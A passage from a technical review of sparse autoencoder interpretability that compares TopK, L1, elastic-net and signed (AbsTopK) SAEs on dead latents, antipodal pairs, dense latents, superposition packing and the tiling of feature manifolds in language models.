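When the TopK SAE had 1,024 latents, the same number as the true dictionary, only about 24 survived at an L0 of 16. Two thirds of those were active on any given input, so the SAE was hardly sparse. The common direction alone accounts for about 41% of the variance in this data, so the TopK SAE recovered little of what distinguishes one direction from another.

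The elastic-net SAE is Chaudhry and colleagues' own design. It changes the L1 loss in two ways:

```
loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢfᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢ²
```

The weight wᵢ falls as a latent's running average activation rises, so latents with a high average shrink little and rarely active ones are penalized more. The squared term encourages overlapping latents to split activation between them. One latent with an activation of 2 has a squared penalty of 4λ₂, while two identical latents with activations of 1 have a combined squared penalty of 2λ₂. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases if the latents' weights are equal. In an appendix, Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the better use of the dictionary to heavier penalties on frequently active latents, but their formula gives those latents lighter penalties. The squared term seems the more plausible cause.

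They also offer a theoretical reason for it. When directions overlap heavily, a small change in the input can cause a large jump in the activations that minimise the L1 loss, and a single-layer encoder can't reproduce such jumps. The squared term limits how fast the ideal activations can change. But with their λ₂ of 0.0001, the guaranteed limit is about 35 units of activation per unit of input, which is too loose to explain much by itself.

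Overlap may not be the only reason TopK lost so many latents. In each input at ρ = 0.9, the common parts of the 16 directions add up to a length of about 30, and their individual parts to only about 2.6. Chaudhry and colleagues start the decoder bias at zero, so at first the common part dominates every latent's score. TopK then selects nearly the same latents on every input, and the rest get no training signal. With ReLU, the same initialization would leave close to half the latents with negative scores on almost all inputs, not far from the 41% that the elastic-net SAE lost at both L0 values. Subtracting the average input before training would remove most of the common part, and the test should be repeated that way before all the lost latents are attributed to overlap.

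Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the TopK SAEs without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, to test the architectures without such aids. The 97.7% figure therefore comes from TopK without this loss on an extreme dataset, and is weak evidence about TopK SAEs as people usually train them.

Chaudhry and colleagues then compared the two SAEs on real activations, at nearly equal L0. The last column gives the absolute cosine with the nearest neighbour, at the 90th percentile of latents:

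| Model | SAE | L0 | Dead latents | Variance explained | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 32.0 | 13.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-70M | Elastic net | 33.9 | 1.3% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 127.8 | 80.3% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Elastic net | 125.8 | 39.3% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The elastic-net dictionary is the more crowded one on Pythia and the less crowded one on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues count the higher value as better on Pythia and the lower value as better on Llama, so it is hard to tell what the measure is supposed to show. We would expect the higher value on Pythia if the squared term keeps overlapping latents in use. On Llama, the SAEs may not have trained for long enough. They were trained on about 3,000 tokens per latent, compared with 50,000 on Pythia. The median nearest neighbour in the elastic-net dictionary was at 0.087,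 where chance predicts about 0.07.

These measures also include the dead latents. In the Llama dictionaries above, only 4% of the TopK pairs consist of two live latents, compared with 37% of the elastic-net pairs. If the dead latents have the lowest cosines, the 90th percentile is near the median of the live latents for TopK but near their 84th percentile for the elastic net. Removing the dead latents would then widen the gap, so including them can either create or hide a difference.

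### The missing measurement

No published study seems to give the signed cosine distribution for L1 and TopK dictionaries of the same language model at equal L0. The closest ones each lack something:

| Study | Rules | Language model | Equal L0 | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | L1, TopK and others | No | Not guaranteed | Absolute |
| Zhang and Wang | L1, TopK and others | Yes | No | Positive, above a threshold |
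| Chaudhry and colleagues | Elastic net, TopK | Yes | Nearly | Absolute |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | JumpReLU, BatchTopK | Yes | Over a range | Absolute |

Several claims about TopK and negative cosines therefore rest only on geometry and toy models:

- TopK favours antipodal pairs.
- It produces fewer of them than L1.
- When k is too high, directions can drift to strongly negative cosines.
- When k is too low, latents pick up negative amounts of features that rarely occur with their own.

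The evidence for near-duplicates is better. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two latents' decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but the latents fired together on only 7 tokens, while the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times. Adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its output.

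There is no comparable check on the TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, for which Chaudhry and colleagues report a largest absolute cosine of 1.000. They interpret this as a sign of nearly identical latents, which is plausible, but two latents pointing in exactly opposite directions would give the same value.

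## Diagnosing latents that point in opposite directions

A dictionary that can reconstruct activations on every side of its decoder bias must contain some negative cosines, because latents can add their directions but never subtract them. Random directions produce many weak ones as well. A particular negative cosine may therefore mean that two latents split one axis of the data between them, that one latent picked up a negative amount of the other's feature through mixing, or nothing at all. The decoder alone often can't distinguish these cases, but the encoder and the activations usually can. (Calculations without a named source are again the author's own, and the cutoffs in the first table are rules of thumb.)

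### Telling the cases apart

| | Split axis | Mixing | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Near −1 | Moderate, such as −0.2 | Between 0 and about −0.12 in the Gemma example |
| Encoder cosine | Near −1 | No fixed value | Near 0 |
| Firing rates | Often above 10% each | Any | Any |
| Firing together | Almost never | Less often than independent latents | About as often as independent latents |
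| Activations projected on the axis | Spread out on both sides of the bias | No further out when the mixed latent fires | No pattern |

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. In the Gemma example, chance can explain a pair with a cosine similarity of −0.1 if it was found by searching the whole dictionary, because a random dictionary of that shape contains pairs near −0.12. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the pair was chosen in advance, for instance because of its labels. The standard deviation for a single random pair is 0.021, so −0.1 is almost five standard deviations from zero.

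We can recognise mixing by projecting the activations, minus the decoder bias, onto one latent's decoder direction and comparing the inputs where the other latent fires with those where both are silent. In the earlier example, latent i's direction had a cosine of −0.20 with feature 0, and the bias supplied 0.4 of that feature. Every input without the feature therefore lies at −0.4 along the feature's direction, whether or not latent i fires. If latent i instead covered the negative half of that axis, the inputs where it fires would lie further in the negative direction than those where both latents are silent. Projections are more reliable here than the firing of feature 0's own latent, because this kind of mixing arises when that latent is left out of the top k when it should be included. Retraining with a larger k is a slower check. If k was too low, the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso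 suggest that the overlap should shrink.

Two latents never firing together is stronger evidence that they are related when each one fires often. If each fires on 40% of tokens and they are independent, they should fire together on 16% of tokens, so a rate near zero is strong evidence that they are not independent. If each fires on only 0.1% of tokens, independent latents should fire together about once per million tokens, so we would probably find no joint firings in a sample of 100,000 even if the latents were unrelated.

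Latents that point in strongly opposed directions but often fire together fit none of the columns. They may be a sign that k is too high, as in the earlier example where spare slots allowed a cosine of −0.8.

The encoder directions need a separate check because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ a lot. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.8 between the two vectors in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in Llama Scope. If two latents have exactly opposite decoder directions and each has an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.8, the cosine between their encoders can be anywhere from −1 to −0.28. If each has an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.55, it can be as high as +0.4. Bal points out that a latent can have a well-placed decoder direction while its activation is almost never in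 the top k. A decoder pair that looks like a split axis may therefore include a latent that hardly ever fires.

### The antipodality score

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues combine the encoder and decoder checks into one number for each latent:

```
sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of  cos(encᵢ, encⱼ) × cos(decᵢ, decⱼ)
```

Here encᵢ is latent i's encoder vector and decᵢ is its decoder direction. The score exceeds 0.9 only if both cosines exceed 0.9 in absolute value, and a pair with opposite decoder directions but perpendicular encoder vectors scores zero. If the directions were random in 2,304 dimensions, a typical latent would score below 0.01. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, because both of their cosines would be close to 1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found scores approaching 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

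They found that the score rises strongly with firing rate in a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope. Most of the dense latents, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in a second JumpReLU SAE, for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, and in two TopK SAEs they trained, one on layer 25 of the same model and one on layer 11 of GPT-2.

So TopK SAEs form antipodal pairs in language models, at least among dense latents. None of these SAEs used an L1 penalty, so we don't know whether L1 would produce more pairs. Dorrell says the pairs match the one-dimensional L1 theory, which also predicts that neither member of a pair fires on more than half of the data. The match is encouraging, but the theory doesn't cover the sparsity rules these SAEs used.

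### Are the dense latents an artefact?

Some researchers have treated dense latents as a training failure and added penalties to remove them. To test this view, Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

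The new SAE had almost no dense latents when the dense subspace was removed, but still had them when the other subspace was removed. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the dimensions that remained after removing the dense subspace. The number of dense latents also settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training didn't reduce it. Together, these results make poor optimisation an unlikely cause of dense latents.

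The comparison matched the number of latents but not the variance in each subspace, and a stricter control would match both. The experiment also doesn't show why the latents come in pairs. The network has an axis along which most tokens have a noticeable value, but the SAE may use two latents to cover it because latent activations can't be negative.

### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs by what they respond to, using an automatic test for each kind:

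| Kind | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | An idea specific to the current text | Over 75% of steering flips in the right direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector's length in those directions |
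| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 |

Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, and those for meaningful words also appear early. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted, so they seem to follow real paragraph structure. Alphabet latents are dense only at the last layer. Their antipodality scores vary widely, so a dense latent isn't always half of an antipodal pair.

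One nullspace pair has a fairly clear function. Its combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction, the entropy fell, but it fell much less when they held the model's normalisation fixed. The model apparently uses this direction to adjust its confidence by changing the overall scale of its activations.

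Some dense latents also point along the decoder bias or in the opposite direction. These may only adjust how much the bias contributes to the reconstruction, so it helps to check a dense latent's cosine with the bias before looking for a meaning. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others span the right subspace but don't line up with the directions the model uses.

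### Pairs whose meaning depends on the text

The context-binding pairs are the hardest to interpret. In one text, one latent of a layer 12 pair seemed to fire on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, they fired on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the axis shared by such a pair works as a register for whichever idea is active, without a fixed meaning.

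To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B passages of at least 400 tokens and recorded the phrases on which each latent of a pair fired. The model then continued each passage without steering, with steering towards the first latent, and with steering towards the second. For each steered run, they first removed the subspace of both latents, then added one latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that passage. A second language model classified each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

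Sun and colleagues measured what share of the flips in judgement caused by steering went in the intended direction. If steering had no consistent effect, about half should, but 81.5% did for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% for one at layer 12. They then repeated the judgement with phrases from other texts. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

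The flips are reasonable evidence that these directions affect what the model writes about. The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence that their meaning changes with the text, because a continuation will resemble phrases from its own passage more than phrases from another one. The highest-scoring pairs are also a selected group, so they may not be typical. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the axes could encode a general property that is hard to put into words, and they don't claim to have proved a binding mechanism. Either way, a label based on a few top examples is unreliable for these latents.

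### Why TopK might form pairs

TopK doesn't penalise large activations, so it doesn't directly push the decoder bias toward the middle of a dense axis. The bias could sit at one end, with a single latent covering the axis, but that latent would take up one of the k slots on nearly every token. If the bias is in the middle and a latent points each way, a token close to the bias on that axis gives both latents low scores. TopK then drops both, and the slot goes to a latent that contributes more to the reconstruction.

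Suppose the values on the axis follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On 38% of tokens, the value is within 0.5σ of the mean. If the bias is at the mean, leaving out the latent's contribution on those tokens adds an average of only 0.08σ² to the squared error. If the bias were 3σ below the mean, the single latent's activation on the same tokens would be about 3σ, and leaving out its contribution would add about 9σ².

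This explanation rests on reasoning, and no published experiment seems to test it. If it is right, pairs should help most when slots are scarce. Gao and colleagues note that when k approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can do well by learning the directions that explain the most variance. Many dense latents began to appear in some of their GPT-2 small SAEs at about k = 256. Slots are plentiful in those SAEs, so if freeing slots is the main reason for pairs, their dense latents should pair up less reliably. If they still pair up, the limits of a linear encoder, which also favour antipodal pairs, would be the better explanation.

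### Letting one latent carry both signs

*AbsTopK*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, removes the ban on negative activations. Its three authors, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, start from sparse coding, which looks for the activations f that minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity cost R:

```
minimise over f:   ½‖x − x̂‖² + λR(f)
prox(u)          = the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)
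one step from 0:   f = prox( W_decᵀ (x − b_dec) )
```

The prox operator maps a list of scores u to nearby activations with a low sparsity penalty. Proximal gradient descent, a standard algorithm for this problem, applies prox repeatedly. An SAE's encoder has the form of a single step of this algorithm, starting from zero activations, with learned weights in place of W_decᵀ.

The choice of R then determines the sparsity rule. If R is the sum of the activations and negative activations are not allowed, prox subtracts λ from each score and clips at zero, which is a shifted ReLU. If R uses the number of active latents instead of the sum, keeping a score u adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds u²/2, so prox keeps scores above √(2λ), as JumpReLU does. If R only limits the number of active latents to k and negative activations are not allowed, the result is TopK. If negative activations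 are allowed, the result is AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores furthest from zero along with their signs. For the scores 3, −4, 1 and −0.5 with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4.

The derivation shows that non-negativity is a separate choice from sparsity, but not whether non-negative or signed activations suit language models better. AbsTopK computes the same function as a TopK SAE with twice as many latents, arranged in antipodal pairs whose encoder and decoder directions are exact opposites. A comparison of AbsTopK and TopK at equal width therefore gives AbsTopK twice as many directions.

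Zhu, Khalili and Zhu compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 latents per dimension, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. Across six benchmark tasks on each of the eight layers, it scored highest in 40 of 48 cases, tied in one and lost in seven. Four of the losses were on sparse probing or RAVEL, which tests whether latents separate different facts about the same thing. They fall on one layer each of Gemma, Pythia and Qwen, and the table doesn't report variation between seeds.

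AbsTopK did best most consistently on two tests that remove selected latents and check whether a classifier loses only the intended information. It had the top score on both tests at every layer. On layer 12 of Gemma, for example, it scored 0.27 on spurious correlation removal, compared with 0.20 for TopK. However, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 audit questioned the reliability of both tests.

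Zhu, Khalili and Zhu also steered models towards safer answers and measured the damage to their general knowledge. The baseline was difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on one set of labelled examples minus the average on another. The results for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B were:

| Method | Safety (HarmBench) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 |
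| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

On the other three layers tested, difference-in-means did slightly better than AbsTopK on safety. AbsTopK's advantage over TopK on knowledge was larger for Gemma, at about two points. These gains are modest but useful for a method that needs no labels to train, though the doubled set of directions could account for some of them.

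Dorrell reports that dense antipodal pairs disappear under this kind of selection, crediting the finding to Sun and colleagues but giving no numbers. We should expect this, since a signed latent already covers both halves of its axis and an opposite latent would add nothing. The signed latent should still be dense. If two latents that never fire together each fire on 35% of tokens, the signed latent that replaces them would fire on about 70%.

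### Do opposite meanings have opposite directions?

The argument for signed latents assumes that concepts such as male and female lie at opposite ends of one axis. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu illustrate this with an AbsTopK latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They don't report how common such latents are.

A small study of Gemma Scope looked for the same relationship in ordinary, non-negative latents. It used automatically written labels to find latents for 20 pairs of concepts with opposite meanings, such as happy and sad. At layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between opposites was close to that of random pairs, in both the encoder and the decoder. As a check on the method, the study compared each latent's encoder vector with its own decoder direction and found an average cosine above 0.7.

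By contrast, a search of the whole decoder for the most opposed latents found pairs that pointed in strongly opposite directions but didn't have opposite meanings. The most extreme pair at layer 10 had a cosine of −0.99. One latent's label described the word "Great" in phrases and titles, and the other's described questions about measurements. The study doesn't report firing rates, but cosines this extreme are typical of the dense pairs that Sun and colleagues describe. If these latents are dense, their labels may not describe them well, so it isn't surprising that the labels aren't opposites.

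The near-zero cosines between antonyms also don't rule out that each pair differs along a single axis. "Man" and "woman" have a lot in common, so their directions might be s + g and s − g, where s is the shared part and g, perpendicular to it, is the difference. If the two parts have equal length, the cosine between the latents is exactly zero. If s is twice as long as g, the cosine is +0.6. In both cases, a signed latent along g could still separate the two words perfectly. The study's results are therefore compatible with the "man" and "woman" example.

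The study also tested steering with the "happy" and "sad" latents, generating 20 answers to "How are you?" in each condition. Adding "sad" made 8 of the 20 answers sadder. Subtracting "happy" made only 2 sadder and left 15 unchanged. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the results give no reason to treat the negative of one latent as its opposite concept.

### One signed latent or two separate ones

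Wieciech and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the two ends of an axis belong together. Each latent in their SAE is inactive within a band around zero. Its activation is positive above the band and negative below it, both along the same decoder direction. They trained the SAE on three kinds of activation in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, with three seeds per setting, and used the Gated SAE, whose latents can't be negative, as the baseline.

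With half as many latents, the signed SAE explained nearly the same share of variance as the Gated SAE at an L0 of 64, with differences ranging from −0.008 to +0.022. However, most of the Gated SAE's latents were often dead, which weakens the evidence for merging pairs. On SmolLM3's feed-forward output, at an L0 of about 121, the Gated SAE had only about 5,400 live latents out of 32,768, while the signed SAE had nearly all of its 16,384. At equal width, the signed SAE did better on feed-forward outputs, slightly worse on attention outputs, and about the same on the activations that pass between layers.

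Depending on the setting, between 4% and 77% of the signed latents were active often enough on both sides for Wieciech and colleagues to measure each side separately. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a signed latent, or between the two latents in a nearly opposite pair from the Gated SAE. For example, one signed latent fired in one direction on the name of an education group, Parent Revolution, and in the other on media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. Combining two unrelated sides in one latent saves space but makes the latent harder to label.

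The case for signed latents is stronger for interventions. Raising or lowering a single signed latent gave two-way control over the model, whereas a pair of supposedly opposite latents did not. Geometry may partly explain this, because equal small steps forwards and backwards along any direction have roughly opposite effects on a smooth function. This is not guaranteed for pairs of latents whose directions are only approximately opposite.

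Merging the dense pairs would free too little space to be worth doing for that reason. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents, which made up 20% of the dense latents there. That implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of roughly 16,000. Merging all of them in pairs would free about 50 latents, or 0.3% of the dictionary.

The two halves of a dense axis are easy to misread separately. If a pair of latents passes the tests for a split axis, we can analyse it as one signed quantity, the first latent's activation minus the second's, without retraining anything. An intervention should then remove both directions before adding either one back, as Sun and colleagues did. Sparse latents that point in opposite directions may instead represent two unrelated features, which a network with too few dimensions can store this way because they rarely occur together.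 Merging those latents would hide that there are two features. It is safer to keep sparse latents separate, even at a cosine of −0.95, unless the examples that activate each one suggest that they are opposite ends of a common scale.

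## Diagnosing many latents in a few dimensions

An antipodal pair puts two latents on one axis. Larger groups of latents can also share a few dimensions, and there are two main explanations. The network may store several separate features there because they rarely occur together. Or it may represent one continuous quantity there, such as the time of year, which the SAE covers with many latents, each responsible for a small region (tiling). Latents for separate features can each have a meaning of their own, while tiling latents make sense only as a group. (Calculations without a named source are again the author's own.)

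### How a network packs separate features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied packing in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their toy network squeezes a list of feature values x into a vector h with fewer dimensions, then tries to recover the list:

```
h  = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ
x̂ᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ · h + bᵢ )
```

Here wᵢ is the network's direction for feature i. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

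If only feature i is present, the readout for any other feature j is ReLU(xᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ) + bⱼ), which should be zero. When the two directions have a negative cosine, ReLU removes the interference. When the cosine is small and positive, a sufficiently negative bⱼ can cancel the interference, but the network must then lengthen wⱼ to restore feature j's own reading. Without the ReLU, the network can do neither and learns only as many features as it has dimensions.

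The feature directions in the trained networks formed regular shapes. To compare these shapes, Elhage and colleagues calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length one, this share is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between the feature's direction and every direction, including its own.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Cosines | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
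| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

In a model that could represent up to 400 features in 30 dimensions, sparser features led to tighter packing. The average stayed near half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, because antipodal pairs worked well in that range. Larger groups often split into small shapes at right angles to one another, so the shapes don't interfere with each other. For example, seven features in three dimensions form a pentagon and an antipodal pair.

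A small calculation shows how the shape depends on sparsity. Suppose a network has only a plane in which to store five independent features, each present on a share p of inputs with strength 1. It could store four of them as two antipodal pairs and drop the fifth. Each pair fails only when both its members are present, which adds 2p² to the average squared error. Dropping the fifth feature adds p(1 − p), even if the network always predicts that feature's average. The network could instead store all five as a pentagon, with directions of length 1.2 and biases of −0.45. The pentagon reads any single feature exactly and makes errors only when several are present. These errors shrink roughly with p², while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only with p, so the pentagon has the lower total error once p falls below about 13%. At p = 5%, its error is 0.030, compared with 0.058 for the pairs.

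Elhage and colleagues did find a pentagon at 5%, although their features varied in strength. When they made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched abruptly to two antipodal pairs made up of the other four features, with the rarer one left out.

Correlations between features also affect the arrangement. In the toy networks, features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. Features that always occur together tended to be at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to their model, and features in real networks surely differ in frequency and importance.

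The role of sparsity has firmer support. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyse a variant with no biases, features of either sign, and a power such as t³ in place of the ReLU. They prove that in d dimensions, when each feature is present with probability p below about 1/d³, overlapping directions can reduce the error by an amount proportional to pd³, while the best reduction without overlap is proportional to pd. Their result doesn't predict pentagons or any other particular shape.

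### Packing degree and the type of readout

The number of features a network has packed into a space depends on how we read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder of a fixed type can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. R² measures the accuracy, and is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a guess no better than the feature's average.

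The simplest example has two independent features in one dimension. Each equals 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ unless both features are present, which happens on a share p² of inputs. The best linear readout depends only on the correlation between f₁ and h. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), and h has variance 2p(1 − p).

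```
ReLU readout:          R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)
best linear readout:   R² = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2
```

With p = 5%, the ReLU readout reaches an R² of 0.95, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The linear readout's R² stays at 1/2 however rare they are, because it can't zero out the negative values of h that the other feature causes. If we require an R² of at least 0.9, the packing degree is 2 for the ReLU readout and 0 for the linear one.

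A mediocre score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, since the feature may share its axis with another. An SAE's encoder ends in a ReLU or a similar nonlinearity, so it can recover both features with an antipodal pair of latents. But no decoder can recover information that the network has lost. For example, Shi and colleagues point out that when three features arranged in a triangle are equally active, they add up to zero, which looks the same as none of them being present.

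### When extra latents go to tiling

Tiling depends more on how the SAE uses its latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the latents as a limited budget. A feature manifold is a feature that needs more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. If different features lie in perpendicular subspaces and each latent serves only one feature, the SAE's loss splits into a sum:

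```
loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …
```

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when nᵢ latents serve it. A one-dimensional feature with a fixed strength needs only one latent. If the feature is a manifold, adding latents can keep lowering the loss, so tiling a common manifold can use up latents that could otherwise represent rare features.

For a circle of radius 1 and an L1 SAE with λ = 0.1, going from 8 to 16 latents lowers the average penalty by about 0.004, or 0.0005 per added latent. The first latent for a new feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 0.9 whenever that feature occurs. Adding latents to the circle therefore lowers the average loss more only if the circle occurs at least about 1,700 times as often as the most common feature that still has no latent. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because if frequency falls with rank to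 the power −1.5, the most common feature occurs 1,700 times as often as the one ranked about 140th. For TopK with only one slot for the plane, a ratio of about 200 is enough.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. Michaud and colleagues derive a threshold at β = α. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If β is smaller, tiling manifolds takes up a growing share of the latents. They also simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data with one manifold whose loss fell slowly as latents were added, and which was also the most common feature. With α = 0.5 and β far below α, the SAE found only 3 million features.

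Real SAEs may not behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on the surfaces of spheres and found that β was only about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is the number needed for an antipodal pair along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result. A likely reason is that a fixed threshold can't confine a latent to a narrow range of angles for both strong and weak inputs. Since features in real networks probably vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against tiling on a large scale.

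They didn't test TopK, which largely avoids this problem by selecting latents by rank, so the argument may not protect TopK SAEs.

Their estimates of α don't settle whether SAEs tile or find new features. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, firing rates fell as rank to the power −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the exponent should be −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, which would favour finding new features over tiling. They also warn that firing rates may not match the frequencies of the network's features, because absorption and tiling both change them.

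### Nearest neighbours in trained SAEs

If an SAE tiles a manifold finely, its latents should have very close neighbours, so Michaud and colleagues measured each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, these similarities were well above chance, but few were extreme. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one they examined more closely, one latent in every such pair never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling anything. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before one latent in each pair died during training.

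Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 7,680 latents on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, and a larger share of its latents had very close neighbours. We can't attribute the difference to L1, because the network differs as well as the sparsity rule. The close neighbours may also be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

A cosine of 0.97 is also a strict cutoff for tiling. It corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so evenly spaced latents on a circle reach it only if there are at least 26. A dictionary could contain many circles of a dozen latents each and still have no live neighbours above 0.97.

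### Three ways to represent a curved set

An SAE can also represent a manifold without tiling it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents serves as coordinate axes for the whole manifold. In shattering, different latents cover different regions and almost never activate on the same input. In dilution, the latents' regions overlap, but no small group is enough to represent the whole manifold.

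The Goodfire team trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. As k increased, the SAEs moved from shattering to compact capture, which peaked near k = 4, and then to dilution. Goodfire's plain-language summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes dilution as lying between shattering and compact capture. That fits the definitions, but dilution appeared last as k rose.

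The team then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with five kinds of SAE, including L1 and TopK. For known concepts such as temperature, colours and years, they added the most useful latents one at a time. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the concept occupies, which indicates dilution. On the temperature manifold, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. On the years manifold, some latents track the last digit of the year and others track the decade. The team averaged the reconstruction results over the kinds of SAE, so these results don't show whether L1 or TopK dilutes more. In maps of the days of the week, TopK latents divide the space by angle, while L1 latents divide it with flat boundaries.

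A search by cosine can miss related latents, because latents that capture a manifold compactly may be perpendicular, and neighbours in a coarse tiling may have low cosines. The Goodfire team tested several measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine failed to group them by concept, but measuring how often one latent fires when another does worked well. So did an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair tends to fire together or separately, after accounting for firing rates and all the other pairs. Its pairwise values should be mostly positive for compact capture, negative for shattering and mixed for dilution. The test was small, but the geometric reasons why cosine can fail are sound. A search by cosine is best at finding fine tilings, and finding none doesn't rule out the other arrangements.

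### A test for clusters

The procedure is to group latents by cosine similarity, find how many dimensions each group spans, plot the activations in those dimensions, and map where each latent fires. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this kind of clustering to find circles for the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

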